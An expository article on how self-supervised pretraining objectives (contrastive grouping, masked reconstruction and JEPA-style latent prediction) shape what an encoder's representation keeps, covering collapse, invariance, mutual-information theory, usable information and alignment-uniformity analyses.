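# How Pretraining Objectives Decide What a Representation Keeps and Discards

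## What a pretraining objective is and what it asks of a representation

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on unlabelled data. The training signal comes from the data itself. The training procedure hides or alters part of an input, and the network has to recover or recognise what changed. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-supervised Learning*, trace the term to robotics, where the relations between different sensors' signals supplied the labels. The method is attractive mostly because it avoids the cost of labelling. Unlabelled photographs are close to free, while the survey quotes a labelling company's price of $6.40 per image for marking out the objects in a photograph.

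This training is usually preparation for something else, hence the name pretraining. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) describes the standard pipeline, which pretrains an encoder on unlabelled data, then uses any available labels either to train the encoder further or to train a small prediction head on top of it. The pretraining objective is the quantity optimised in the first stage, usually a loss, which training reduces. Developers have to choose it before the network is used for any of its eventual tasks.

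A photograph of a red car parked in front of a brick wall, facing left, contains 150,528 numbers when scaled to 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. The encoder turns these into another list of numbers, the representation, which later tasks use as their input. ResNet-50, a convolutional network common in this research, produces 2,048 numbers. A vision transformer, the other usual choice, cuts the photograph into 196 square patches and produces a vector for each.

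Suppose the later task (the downstream task) is to name the model of the car. One way to use the representation is a linear probe. The encoder stays frozen, and a linear classifier or regression learns to read the answer off its output. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, write the regression version as

$$\hat{\beta}=\arg\min_{\beta}\;\|y-Z\beta\|_2^2+\lambda\|\beta\|_2^2$$

where $Z$ has one row for each photograph's representation, $y$ holds the correct answers, $\beta$ is the list of weights to find, and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights. A nearest-neighbour test needs no training at all: it finds the labelled photographs whose representations lie closest to the new one, often 20 of them, and takes their majority label. Fine-tuning goes further than either and continues training the whole encoder on the labelled photographs.

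A pretrained network's score depends heavily on how it is tested. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) tested one on a dataset of car models, where a linear probe got 60.0% right and fine-tuning got 92.1%. An identical network trained from random weights, without pretraining, reached 91.3%, so with enough labels a fine-tuned score may be a poor measure of what pretraining supplied. Pretraining helped much more when labels were scarce. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, using 1% of the labels, or about 13 photographs per class. The right class was among its top five guesses 75.5% of the time, against 48.4% for a network trained on those labels alone.

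### Three losses for one photograph

A **grouping objective** begins by making two views of the car photograph. Chen and colleagues crop it at random, distort its colours and blur it, so one view might show the bonnet in a bluish tint and the other most of the car in grey. The network computes a vector for each view, and for views of many other photographs. The usual loss is InfoNCE:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}}=-\log\frac{w_0}{w_0+w_1+\dots+w_K},\qquad w_i=e^{\,s(u,v_i)/\tau}$$

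Here $w_i$ is the weight of candidate $i$, $u$ is the vector for the first view and $v_0$ is the vector for the second. The vectors $v_1,\dots,v_K$ belong to views of other photographs, called negatives. The function $s$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the weights. At $\tau=0.1$, a candidate whose similarity is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight.

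The formula amounts to a multiple-choice question in which the network must pick, from $K+1$ candidates, the one that comes from the same photograph as $u$. The fraction is the probability the network gives to the right answer. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which gave the loss its name, also shows that lowering the loss raises a lower bound on mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In the largest batches that Chen and colleagues used, $K$ was 16,382.

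Two crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, so without the colour distortion a network could identify the matching crop from colour alone and learn little about cars.

A **reconstruction objective** works on a single damaged copy. In the masked autoencoder of He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, a random 75% of the patches disappear, 147 of the 196. The encoder processes the 49 that remain. A smaller network, the decoder, receives the encoder's output together with a placeholder marking the position of each missing patch, and paints in the pixels. The loss is

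$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{j\in\Omega}\|\hat{x}_j-x_j\|_2^2$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of masked patches and $|\Omega|$ their number, $x_j$ is the list of 768 true pixel values in patch $j$, and $\hat{x}_j$ is the decoder's guess. The double bars with the squares mean the sum of squared differences. (In practice the loss also averages over pixels, which only rescales it.) Visible patches do not count. After pretraining the decoder goes in the bin and the encoder works on whole photographs.

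So much of the image is hidden because a few missing patches of wall would be easy to fill in by continuing the neighbouring bricks, without recognising what the photograph shows. He and colleagues found that linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet climbed from 54.6% to 73.5% as they raised the masked share towards 75%. The loss still doesn't distinguish between parts of the picture, so an error on a patch of brick adds as much to it as an equal error on a patch of car.

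**Latent prediction** also hides part of the photograph, but the network predicts the representation of the missing part, not its pixels. The main family is JEPA, short for joint-embedding predictive architecture. Its version for images, I-JEPA, comes from *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023). The method picks four target blocks, each covering 15–20% of the photograph, and one large context block, from which it cuts any overlap with the targets. One encoder processes the context. A second, the target encoder, processes the entire photograph, and its output at the four blocks becomes the thing to predict. A predictor network takes the context encoder's output and the positions of a target block, and makes its guess:

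$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}}=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\sum_{j\in B_i}\|\hat{s}_j-s_j\|_2^2$$

$B_i$ is the set of patches in block $i$, $s_j$ is the target encoder's vector for patch $j$, and $\hat{s}_j$ is the predicted vector. The formula is nearly the same as the one for reconstruction, with representations in place of pixels. The hope is that if the target encoder leaves out the exact grain of the bricks, the predictor won't have to supply it either.

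Gradient descent, which adjusts weights to lower a loss, changes only the context encoder and the predictor. Blocking the gradient on the target side (a "stop-gradient") keeps training from simply making the targets easier to predict. The target encoder's weights $\bar{\theta}$ instead slowly follow the context encoder's weights $\theta$ by the rule $\bar{\theta}\leftarrow m\bar{\theta}+(1-m)\theta$. In the image experiments in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026), $m$ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1.

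### Collapse

A model trained with latent prediction can reach zero loss without learning anything useful if both encoders give every photograph the same vector. This failure is called collapse. Balestriero and LeCun distinguish complete collapse, where all representations are nearly identical, from dimensional collapse, where they vary only within a low-dimensional subspace.

InfoNCE gives complete collapse a high loss. If every vector is the same, all the candidates tie, the fraction is $1/(K+1)$, and the loss equals $\log(K+1)$, the same as for random guessing and about 9.7 with 16,382 negatives. Reconstruction also penalizes collapse, because a decoder given a constant representation can do no better than output an average patch at each position, whatever the photograph, so the squared error stays high. As the I-JEPA paper states, this requires that the decoder not receive much information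 about the picture by some other route. Otherwise, it could reconstruct the picture without the encoder.

The formula for latent prediction does not itself prevent collapse, in which every input gets the same representation, so the protection has to come from how training proceeds. Clear early evidence comes from *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020). Its method, BYOL, matches two augmented views of a photograph, as grouping methods do, but it uses no negatives and borrows from latent prediction by training one network, through an added predictor, to predict the output of a slowly updated copy. The full method reached 72.5% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe. Accuracy fell to 0.2% without the predictor and 0.3% without the slow copy, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing.

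Why the combination works is less certain. Grill and colleagues first observed that a network with random weights reached 1.4% accuracy under a linear probe, while a second network trained to predict its outputs reached 18.8%. Predicting a poor representation can therefore produce a better one, which can then serve as the next target. They hypothesise that collapse is possible but training tends to move away from it, because when the predictor is close to optimal, the remaining error is the part of the target that the trained network's output cannot account for, and discarding information can never reduce that error. In support, they removed the slow copy, made the predictor learn faster instead, and still reached 66.5%.

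This complicates the idea that an objective decides what a representation keeps. In latent prediction, a useless solution minimizes the loss, and the update rule steers training away from it. "The objective" here therefore has to include both the loss and the update rule. Balestriero and LeCun prefer to put the safeguard back into the loss. LeJEPA adds a term that pushes the representations towards an isotropic Gaussian, a distribution spread equally in every direction, and drops the stop-gradient and the second encoder. It reached 79% on ImageNet with a linear probe. Giakoumoglou and colleagues, writing a year later, still describe the slowly updated target encoder as standard practice and keep it in their own method.

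### Older forms of the same ideas

Reconstruction is the oldest of the three. An autoencoder compresses an input and then reconstructs it, a definition that also covers principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. Balestriero and LeCun trace learning by reconstruction in neural networks to work by Rumelhart and colleagues in 1986. Soon afterwards Linsker, in *Towards an Organizing Principle for a Layered Perceptual Network*, proposed the "infomax" principle that each layer should convey as much information about its input as noise and wiring allow. He showed that the statistics of the inputs and the noise jointly determine which attributes a layer encodes, and that the others are "lost in the noise". Becker and Hinton took an early step toward grouping in *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms*. They trained small modules, each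 looking at a different but related part of the input, to produce outputs that agree. The network discovered depth in pairs of dot patterns with no prior knowledge of a third dimension. In the 2010s researchers turned to hand-made puzzles called pretext tasks, such as putting shuffled patches back in order, colouring a grey photograph or predicting how far it had been rotated. Chen and colleagues object that such ad hoc tasks limit how general the resulting representations can be.

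### Invariance, nuisance and bias

Whether a representation keeps information about rotation depends on the objective. A network trained to predict how far a photograph of a car has been rotated must keep track of which way is up. If a grouping objective instead includes rotation among the alterations that produce its views, the network does better by ignoring rotation. A representation is invariant to a change if the change leaves it the same, in which case it holds no information about that change.

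Chen and colleagues measured this effect in a model whose loss acts on the output of a small extra network, the projection head, rather than directly on the representation. They discard the head after pretraining. After adding rotation to the augmentations, they trained small classifiers to predict which of four rotations a view had undergone. The classifiers were right 67.6% of the time when given the representation before the head, but only 25.6% of the time when given the head's output, where guessing would give 25%. The pressure towards invariance was strongest at the head's output, and discarding the head preserved much of the information the loss would have removed.

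High similarity between the representations of altered copies of an image is not enough to establish invariance. In *From Alignment to Prediction*, Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026) report a similarity of 0.988 for BYOL, 0.950 for I-JEPA and 1.000 for a masked autoencoder, which they attribute to pixel-level reconstruction. A collapsed encoder, which maps every image to the same vector, would also score 1.000, so these scores mean little without the similarity between different photographs for comparison.

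Whether an invariance helps depends on the task. A representation that ignores a car's colour may need fewer labelled examples to identify the model, because colour is a nuisance feature, irrelevant to that task, but colour matters when searching for a stolen red car. Unlabelled photographs don't determine which of these tasks will come up, and many encoders are compatible with the same photographs. Choosing an objective, with its views or masks, introduces an inductive bias, which is a preference among solutions that the data alone does not settle. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* argues that the biases from hand-crafted augmentations can hurt some downstream tasks, and that classifying a photograph does not call for the same invariances as outlining each object in it.

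### Present or readable

Saying that a representation "keeps" the direction the car faces can mean two things. The weaker claim is that the information is present, meaning that some procedure, however complex, could recover it. The stronger claim is that the information is readable, meaning that a readout of limited power, such as a linear probe, can recover it.

A representation can contain information that a linear classifier can't reliably extract. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, each either +1 or −1, and the car faces left exactly when the two have the same sign. Anyone who knows this rule can recover the direction without error, but no linear classifier on the two numbers gets more than three of the four combinations right. Raw pixels are an extreme example of the same problem. They contain everything the photograph shows, but they are a poor representation for naming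 cars because the answer depends on them in such a complicated way.

A failed linear probe does not show that an objective discarded information. Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Objectives Matter*, found that a deeper probe could use class information in a masked autoencoder's representation that a linear one missed. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can overstate what the frozen representation contains, because it retrains the encoder on the original photographs and can recover details that the representation had dropped. The two tests gave different results when He and colleagues deepened their masked autoencoder's decoder from one block to eight. Linear-probe accuracy rose from 65.5% to 73.5%, while fine-tuned accuracy rose only from 84.8% to 84.9%.

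## The argument that the objective decides what is kept

The view that a pretraining objective decides what a representation keeps rests on a short argument:

1. A representation has limited capacity, so it cannot keep everything about its input.
2. Unlabelled data do not determine which properties of the input later tasks will need.
3. Something else must therefore supply the preference, and in pretraining that is the objective, including its views or masks.

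Each step of the argument can fail. A representation large enough to hold the whole input may discard nothing, and then the objective can only decide how the information is arranged. This could happen in practice. ResNet-50 reduces the 150,528 numbers of the car photograph to 2,048, but ViT-Base, a common size of vision transformer, produces 768 numbers for each of 196 patches, which is 150,528 again. The data can also limit what the objective decides. If every car in a collection stands in front of the same white studio wall, the encoder has no differences in background to keep or discard. Finally, the conclusion assumes that no other part of the training procedure determines which information the encoder prefers to keep. If that preference comes mostly from the network's architecture, changing the objective will change little.

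### Nine bits and two views

Suppose each image has a shape, a colour and a background, each chosen independently from 8 equally likely values. Three yes-or-no answers identify one of 8 values, so each property carries 3 bits and the image carries 9. If augmentation picks a new random colour for every view, two views of the same image share only the shape and background, which together carry 6 bits.

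The usual measure of sharing is mutual information,

$$I(A;B)=H(A)-H(A\mid B)$$

where $H(A)$, the entropy, is the uncertainty about $A$ and $H(A\mid B)$ is the uncertainty left after seeing $B$. An idealised grouping objective maximises $I(Z_1;Z_2)$, where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the representations of two views. InfoNCE raises a lower bound on this quantity.

Suppose the encoder has room for only 3 bits. A code that stores the colour scores 0, because the colour of one view predicts nothing about the other. A code that stores either the shape or the background scores 3. If shape and background are each written as three binary digits, a code that records whether the two digits match at each position also scores 3. This code is the same for both views, but it reveals nothing about the shape alone or the background alone. The objective therefore rules out storing colour but does not determine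 which of the other codes the encoder learns.

With room for 6 bits, the best code stores shape and background and drops colour, as the argument predicts. With room for 9 bits, the encoder can copy the whole image. The copy also scores 6, so keeping the colour doesn't worsen the score.

### Sufficient and minimal representations

A representation $Z$ of an input $X$ is sufficient for a task with answer $Y$ if it holds as much information about $Y$ as $X$ does, so that $I(Z;Y)=I(X;Y)$. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023) point out in *To Compress or Not to Compress* that a plain copy of the input is sufficient, even though it extracts nothing. Theorists therefore also require the representation to be minimal, meaning that of all sufficient representations, it retains the least information about the input.

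Domb (2026), in *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal*, gives a self-contained proof that the minimal representation merges two inputs exactly when they give the same probabilities for every possible answer. If the task is to name the shape, all 64 images with the same shape become one point and the code needs 3 bits. The information bottleneck, a method from 1999, relaxes the requirement to keep all information about the answer, letting the representation lose a little of it in exchange for more compression.

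Pretraining has no $Y$, so the second view stands in for it. The minimal sufficient code for predicting the second view is the 6-bit one, shape and background. Whether that code serves the real task depends on an assumption that Tsai, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Self-supervised Learning from a Multi-view Perspective*, state precisely. Call the input $X$, the second view $S$ and the information the task requires $T$. The multi-view assumption is

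$$I(X;T\mid S)\le\epsilon$$

In words, once $S$ is known, the input adds at most $\epsilon$ bits about the task. Under this assumption, Tsai and colleagues prove that a sufficient self-supervised representation $Z$ satisfies

$$I(X;T)\;\ge\; I(Z;T)\;\ge\; I(X;T)-\epsilon$$

and that even the minimal one carries $I(X;S\mid T)$ bits of irrelevant information, because the views share them. If the task is to name the shape, $\epsilon$ is 0 and the guarantee is perfect, at the price of 3 useless bits about the background. If the task is to name the colour, $\epsilon$ is 3, and the theorem guarantees only that the representation holds at least 0 bits about it.

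Tsai and colleagues consider the assumption mild for ordinary augmentations, which they say change an image's style but not its content. They also list cases where it fails, such as noise heavy enough to hide the object, or masking so many words of a sentence that the rest give too little context.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, call it overly idealistic to assume that the views share all the information a task needs. In their example, a video stream is paired with its audio, and the information the two share is enough to identify a person but not to track an object. They prove that the minimal sufficient representation loses exactly the task information that the views do not share, and that other sufficient representations lose no more and often less. They add a term to the training objective that increases the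 information each representation holds about its own view, for example by reconstructing the view. This improved three existing methods on classification, detection and segmentation.

The theorem is sound, but it applies to trained networks only if training produces a nearly minimal representation. Wang and colleagues argue that it does, since all the supervision for one view comes from the other. The 9-bit copy shows that the objective alone doesn't guarantee this, because the score doesn't penalise extra information. The rotation test of Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since the representation before the projection head still held much of the information that the loss favoured dropping.

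Work on data with several modalities, such as images with text, now often starts from the concern that an objective may discard information a task needs. *Towards Comprehensive Information-theoretic Multi-view Learning* (2025) drops the assumption that the information shared between views is enough for the task, and learns separate compressed codes for what the views share and what is unique to each. *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) describes how contrastive learning discards what only one modality contains, while methods that maximise information keep too much that no task needs.

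### InfoMin: share only what the task needs

If the shared information determines what the encoder learns, then the views are the place to control it. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, propose the InfoMin rule. For a known task with answer $y$, the best views of an image $x$ solve

$$\min_{v_1,v_2} I(v_1;v_2)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(v_1;y)=I(v_2;y)=I(x;y)$$

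so each view keeps everything relevant to the task and the two share nothing else. For naming shapes, the rule says to redraw the background as well as the colour, which leaves 3 shared bits. The tie between shape and background in the 3-bit code then disappears. Views that share less than the task needs lose relevant information, and views that share more pass on nuisance features.

To test how much the content shared between two views affects what an encoder learns, Tian and colleagues made videos of handwritten digits drifting across a photograph. One view was a run of past frames. The other was a single image built to match the next frame in the digit, its position, the background, or some combination of these. After contrastive training, they fitted a linear probe to predict each of the three factors. Guessing would give an error of about 90% on the digit and the background, which have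 ten classes each.

| What the views share | Digit error | Background error | Error in locating the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 pixels |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 pixels |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 pixels |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 pixels |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 pixels |
| (Training with labels) | 3.4% | 45.3% | 0.93 pixels |

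When the views shared only the digit, the encoder was good at digits and almost useless for backgrounds, and the reverse held when they shared only the background. This strongly supports the argument, because the network and the loss stayed the same while the shared content changed. When the views shared all three properties, the digit error was 88.8%, near chance, so sharing a property does not guarantee that the encoder learns it. Tian and colleagues suggest that the background carries the most bits and gives the encoder a shortcut for matching views. When the views shared only position, the digit error was 57.9%, far below chance, so the encoder retained some information about the digit even though the views did not share it.

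Tian and colleagues argue that two views of an image should share only the information the task needs. They tested this on real photographs by taking two patches of 64 by 64 pixels from the same image and moving them apart. As the estimated mutual information between the patches fell, classification accuracy on two other datasets rose and then dropped, peaking at an offset of 128 pixels. They also used the rule to design stronger augmentations, which reached 73.0% on ImageNet with a linear probe, against 69.3% for the method of Chen and colleagues on the same network. That gain is weaker evidence for the rule than the patch experiment, because the new recipe added several augmentations at once, and reduced mutual information is only one description of what changed.

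Applying the rule also requires knowing the task, which is unknown during pretraining. Tian and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement by training a generator to recolour images so that their colour channels shared as little information as possible. Starting from red-green-blue images, this gave 82.4% accuracy on a ten-class dataset, barely above the 81.5% from the unaltered channels, and results varied widely between runs. Starting from a colour space that separates brightness from colour, it lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 84.3%. Accuracy rose to 86.0% and 87.0% respectively when they also gave the generator 5,000 labelled images, which indicated what information to preserve, as the unlabelled images could not.

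### Mutual information does not explain the success

A deeper problem than the survival of colour is that any one-to-one assignment of 9-bit codes to the 512 possible images scores 6, however scrambled it is. If mutual information determined how good a representation is, all of these codes would be equally good.

Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) tested this experimentally in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*. They used the top and bottom halves of handwritten digit images as two views, and built encoders that are invertible whatever their weights, so the true mutual information between the two representations was constant. Training on InfoNCE still raised both the estimated mutual information and the accuracy of a linear classifier, which exceeded the roughly 85% it reached on raw pixels. They then trained the same invertible architecture to make linear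 classification as hard as possible. Accuracy fell well below that of raw pixels, although the true mutual information was still at its maximum. Lossless compression shows the same thing without any training. A PNG file preserves every bit of the image, but a linear classifier would probably do worse on the file than on the pixels.

Their results on the scoring function, the $s$ in the InfoNCE formula, are even harder to reconcile with the idea that more mutual information is better. A more flexible scoring function should give a tighter bound. When the scoring function was a small neural network, one of their two estimators came closer to the true mutual information, but the representations were barely better than raw pixels. A simple bilinear function gave a looser bound but better representations.

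The example suggests one reason. If the loss compares whole vectors by cosine similarity, a random colour makes matching views less similar, so keeping the 9-bit copy raises the loss. The scoring function then accounts for part of an effect that the theory attributes to mutual information. It doesn't account for all of it, because cosine similarity still doesn't distinguish a plain code for shape from the code that records matching digits. The encoder will favour one of these codes only if it is easier to learn, which depends on the encoder's architecture.

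*Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization* (2018) had already reported that maximising information between the complete input and the encoder's output is often insufficient, and that averaging over local regions of the input works better. Tschannen and colleagues prefer to explain the success of InfoNCE through metric learning, in which a network learns distances that place matching items closer together than non-matching ones. Their experiments are small, but the central objection doesn't depend on them because it follows from the definition of mutual information.

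*Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization* (2025) still defends the information-maximising account. It derives a broad class of methods from that account and tracks three estimates of mutual information, all of which rise almost steadily as a small encoder trains on synthetic data. The rising estimates do not answer the objection, because estimates also rose in the 2019 experiment, where the true value could not change. *Multimodal Datasets with Controllable Mutual Information* (2025) treats the matter as open and provides datasets in which the true value is known.

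### Counting only usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, trace the problem with mutual information to its assumption that whoever receives the data has unlimited computing power. An intercepted message in code has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decipher it. Mutual information also obeys the data processing inequality, so no computation on $X$ can increase its information about $Y$. By that measure, no encoder can improve on raw pixels, and representation learning looks pointless.

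They therefore fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed readouts, such as all linear classifiers, and count only what those can use:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X),\qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

$f[x](y)$ is the probability that readout $f$ assigns to the correct answer $y$ given $x$. The second formula is the lowest average log loss that any allowed readout can reach, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the same quantity for readouts that receive no input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If it contains only linear regressions with fixed Gaussian noise, usable information is proportional to $R^2$, the share of variance that the regression explains, so a linear probe already measures usable information.

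The measure gives different values to codes that have the same mutual information. The table below is in bits, and its readout is a linear classifier that receives each binary digit as +1 or −1.

| What the code stores | Size | Shared between views | Shape, present | Shape, usable | Colour, present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Matches between shape and background digits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
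| Shape, background | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Shape, background, colour | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Matches, background, colour | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The last row hides the shape in the same way as the pair of signs hid the direction of the car: the background digits and the matches together determine it, but a linear readout gets nothing. (Guessing a single shape digit correctly three times in four doesn't help, because log loss charges more for the confident mistakes than it gains from the successes.)

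The argument's premise about capacity is also easier to defend in terms of usable information. A vector of 2,048 numbers might in principle encode a whole photograph, but a linear regression can read at most 2,048 uncorrelated quantities from it exactly. Even an encoder that discards nothing may therefore be able to make only some of the information readable.

Measuring usable information requires choosing $\mathcal{V}$, and the deeper probe of Shekhar and colleagues showed that this choice can change the result. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) acknowledges that what a learner can use depends on both the representation and the learner's own biases. Usable information is also only a measure, so it explains why a linear probe does better on one code than on another, but not why training on InfoNCE tends to find the better code.

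### The view in 2026

Recent statements of the argument tend to be broader and less tied to mutual information. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Objectives to Applications*, survey self-supervised learning for audio and organise it by what each objective requires. They treat the objective as a main source of pressure on the representation, because it defines which information should be "preserved, suppressed, recovered, abstracted, or aligned". Contrastive objectives favour features that survive background noise and channel distortion, but lose some fine detail. Reconstruction keeps rich acoustic detail, but may use capacity to encode background noise.

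Other audio methods train a network to predict discrete tokens, usually made by clustering sounds beforehand. This encourages the network to keep phonetic or event-level structure and drop redundant variation. The survey notes that these targets move part of the inductive bias into the procedure that makes the tokens, rather than removing it. If the clusters reflect shallow acoustic differences, so will the representation. The survey also pairs each objective with architectures suited to it, so it does not treat the objective as the only cause of what a representation keeps.

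*Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) supports the view more directly. It compares masked autoencoders with latent prediction on three-dimensional brain scans, across seven combinations of dataset and task. How well the representations transferred depended on the specific objective as well as its broad family. Auxiliary loss terms introduced their own biases and did not help in every case. Fine-tuning then reorganised the representations to a degree that varied with the task and the objective.

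In *Position*, Lao (2026) argues that the preference comes from people, who choose the invariances and the data, so learning without labels still involves human supervision. For example, treating an image and its mirror image as equivalent is sensible for recognising most objects but harmful for road signs, where a flip can reverse the meaning. Lao accepts that learning without assumptions is not feasible and asks researchers to disclose the ones they make.

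Lao's point about data weakens the premise that unlabelled images leave the choice open. A photographer who centres an object has marked it as important, and an image search for "cup" mostly returns cups with the handle on the right. Lao reports that DINO encoders, which learn by matching views, score higher on ImageNet as their training set of object-centred photographs grows, but lower when the added images are more generic. Since ImageNet is itself object-centred, part of that drop may come from a poorer match between the training and test images.

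The same thing happens in the nine-bit example if the photographer uses only two backgrounds. The background then carries 1 bit, so a 3-bit code must now hold at least 2 bits about the shape to reach the top score, even though the objective and the augmentation have not changed.

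## The case for grouping objectives

People who pretrain an encoder seldom know what its later tasks will need, but they often know which changes to an input should not matter. Someone with a million unlabelled photographs may not know whether the encoder will be used to sort holiday pictures or count lorries. In either case, the right answer is unlikely to depend on a slight blur or a small shift in the crop. Grouping objectives use this knowledge as a training signal.

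Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison (2022), in *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions*, put the idea precisely. Let $g(a)$ be the best guess at a task's label from a single view $a$. They look for one representation that serves every task whose best guess barely changes between two views of the same image:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g(a_1)-g(a_2))^2\big]\le\varepsilon$$

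They consider this a fairly weak condition, because any label that one view predicts well will satisfy it. For a fixed original image and label, the errors of the guesses from two views are independent and have the same distribution, so the average product of the two errors cannot be negative. The average squared difference between the guesses is therefore at most twice the average squared error of one guess. If a single view predicts a label with a squared error of 0.05, the condition holds with $\varepsilon=0.10$, whatever the label means. The proof requires only that the augmentations were chosen without looking at the labels.

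The condition can hold even when the augmentation has removed the information a task needs. If recolouring removes all trace of a car's original colour, the best guess at that colour is the same for every view, so the guess is perfectly stable but useless.

Grouping objectives also avoid reconstructing a high-dimensional input, which can be very difficult, because they only have to compare representations (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021, *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*).

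### Alignment and uniformity

Mutual information does not explain why training on InfoNCE finds one code and not another. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, therefore analyse the loss itself instead of treating it as a bound on something else. They take encoders whose output vectors all have length 1, and so lie on a sphere, and define two quantities:

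$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|_2^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}=\log\,\mathbb{E}\;e^{-2\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2^2}$$

Here $x$ and $x^+$ are views of the same image, while $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws. The alignment loss is low when views of one image get nearby vectors, and the uniformity loss is low when the vectors of different images spread evenly over the sphere. A collapsed encoder has perfect alignment but a uniformity loss of 0, the worst possible value. Nearly all pairs of random vectors on a high-dimensional sphere are close to right angles, which gives a squared distance of about 2 and a uniformity loss of about −4.

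Wang and Isola prove that as the number of negatives $K$ grows, InfoNCE separates into two terms:

$$\lim_{K\to\infty}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}}-\log K\big)=-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,e^{f(x)^\top f(x')/\tau}\Big]$$

Only a perfectly aligned encoder minimises the first term, and perfectly uniform encoders, where they exist, minimise the second. With a finite collection of photographs, no encoder can be both, because perfect alignment maps all views of a photograph to a single point, and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere. Training therefore has to trade alignment against uniformity.

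To check that the two quantities matter in practice, Wang and Isola trained 306 encoders on STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, varying the loss weights, temperature, batch size and other settings. The best encoders had low values on both measures. Training on the two losses alone gave 81.15% accuracy with a linear probe, against 80.46% for the best InfoNCE encoder. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet the accuracies were 74.60% and 72.80%, and on the full dataset they were nearly equal (67.69% and 67.5%). The advantage did not carry over to text. When neighbouring sentences from books served as the two views, the best InfoNCE encoder classified 77.5% of film reviews correctly, against 73.8% for the best encoder trained on the two losses.

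A pattern across hundreds of encoders could have some other cause, so one encoder that had been trained at a poor temperature was also trained further in three ways. Optimising alignment alone made uniformity and accuracy worse, and optimising uniformity alone made alignment and accuracy worse. Optimising the two together steadily raised accuracy. This is good evidence that a useful encoder needs both alignment and uniformity.

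However, alignment and uniformity are defined without reference to what the photographs show. An encoder that arranges photographs by background colour can be as aligned and as uniform as one that arranges them by foreground object, provided the background colour and the object stay the same between views.

### Why the most stable features win

*Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) gives a more specific account of what the encoder learns. It defines a graph with a node for every possible augmented image. The weight of the edge between two nodes is the probability of drawing those two images together as views of one photograph. The edge between a crop of a cat and a crop of a dog has a weight near zero, because almost no photograph could produce both. Two very different images of French bulldogs may have no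 edge between them either, but a chain of intermediate bulldog images connects them. Dog images therefore form a region of the graph with many internal edges and few that leave it.

Spectral clustering, an older method, finds such regions from the eigenvectors of a graph's matrix of edge weights. HaoChen and colleagues show that a loss much like InfoNCE does the same job:

$$\mathcal{L}(f)=-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big]$$

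where $x^-$ is a view of an independently drawn photograph. To derive it, let $w_{xx'}$ be the weight of an edge and $w_x$ the total weight at a node. Dividing each $w_{xx'}$ by $\sqrt{w_xw_{x'}}$ gives a normalised matrix $\bar{A}$. Now look for the matrix $F$ with $k$ columns that minimises $\|\bar{A}-FF^\top\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared differences between entries. Write the row of $F$ for image $x$ as $\sqrt{w_x}\,f(x)$ and multiply out the square. One of the resulting terms does not involve $f$, and the other two are the two terms of the loss. By a classical theorem on approximating matrices, the best $F$ consists of the $k$ leading eigenvectors of $\bar{A}$, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, up to a rotation.

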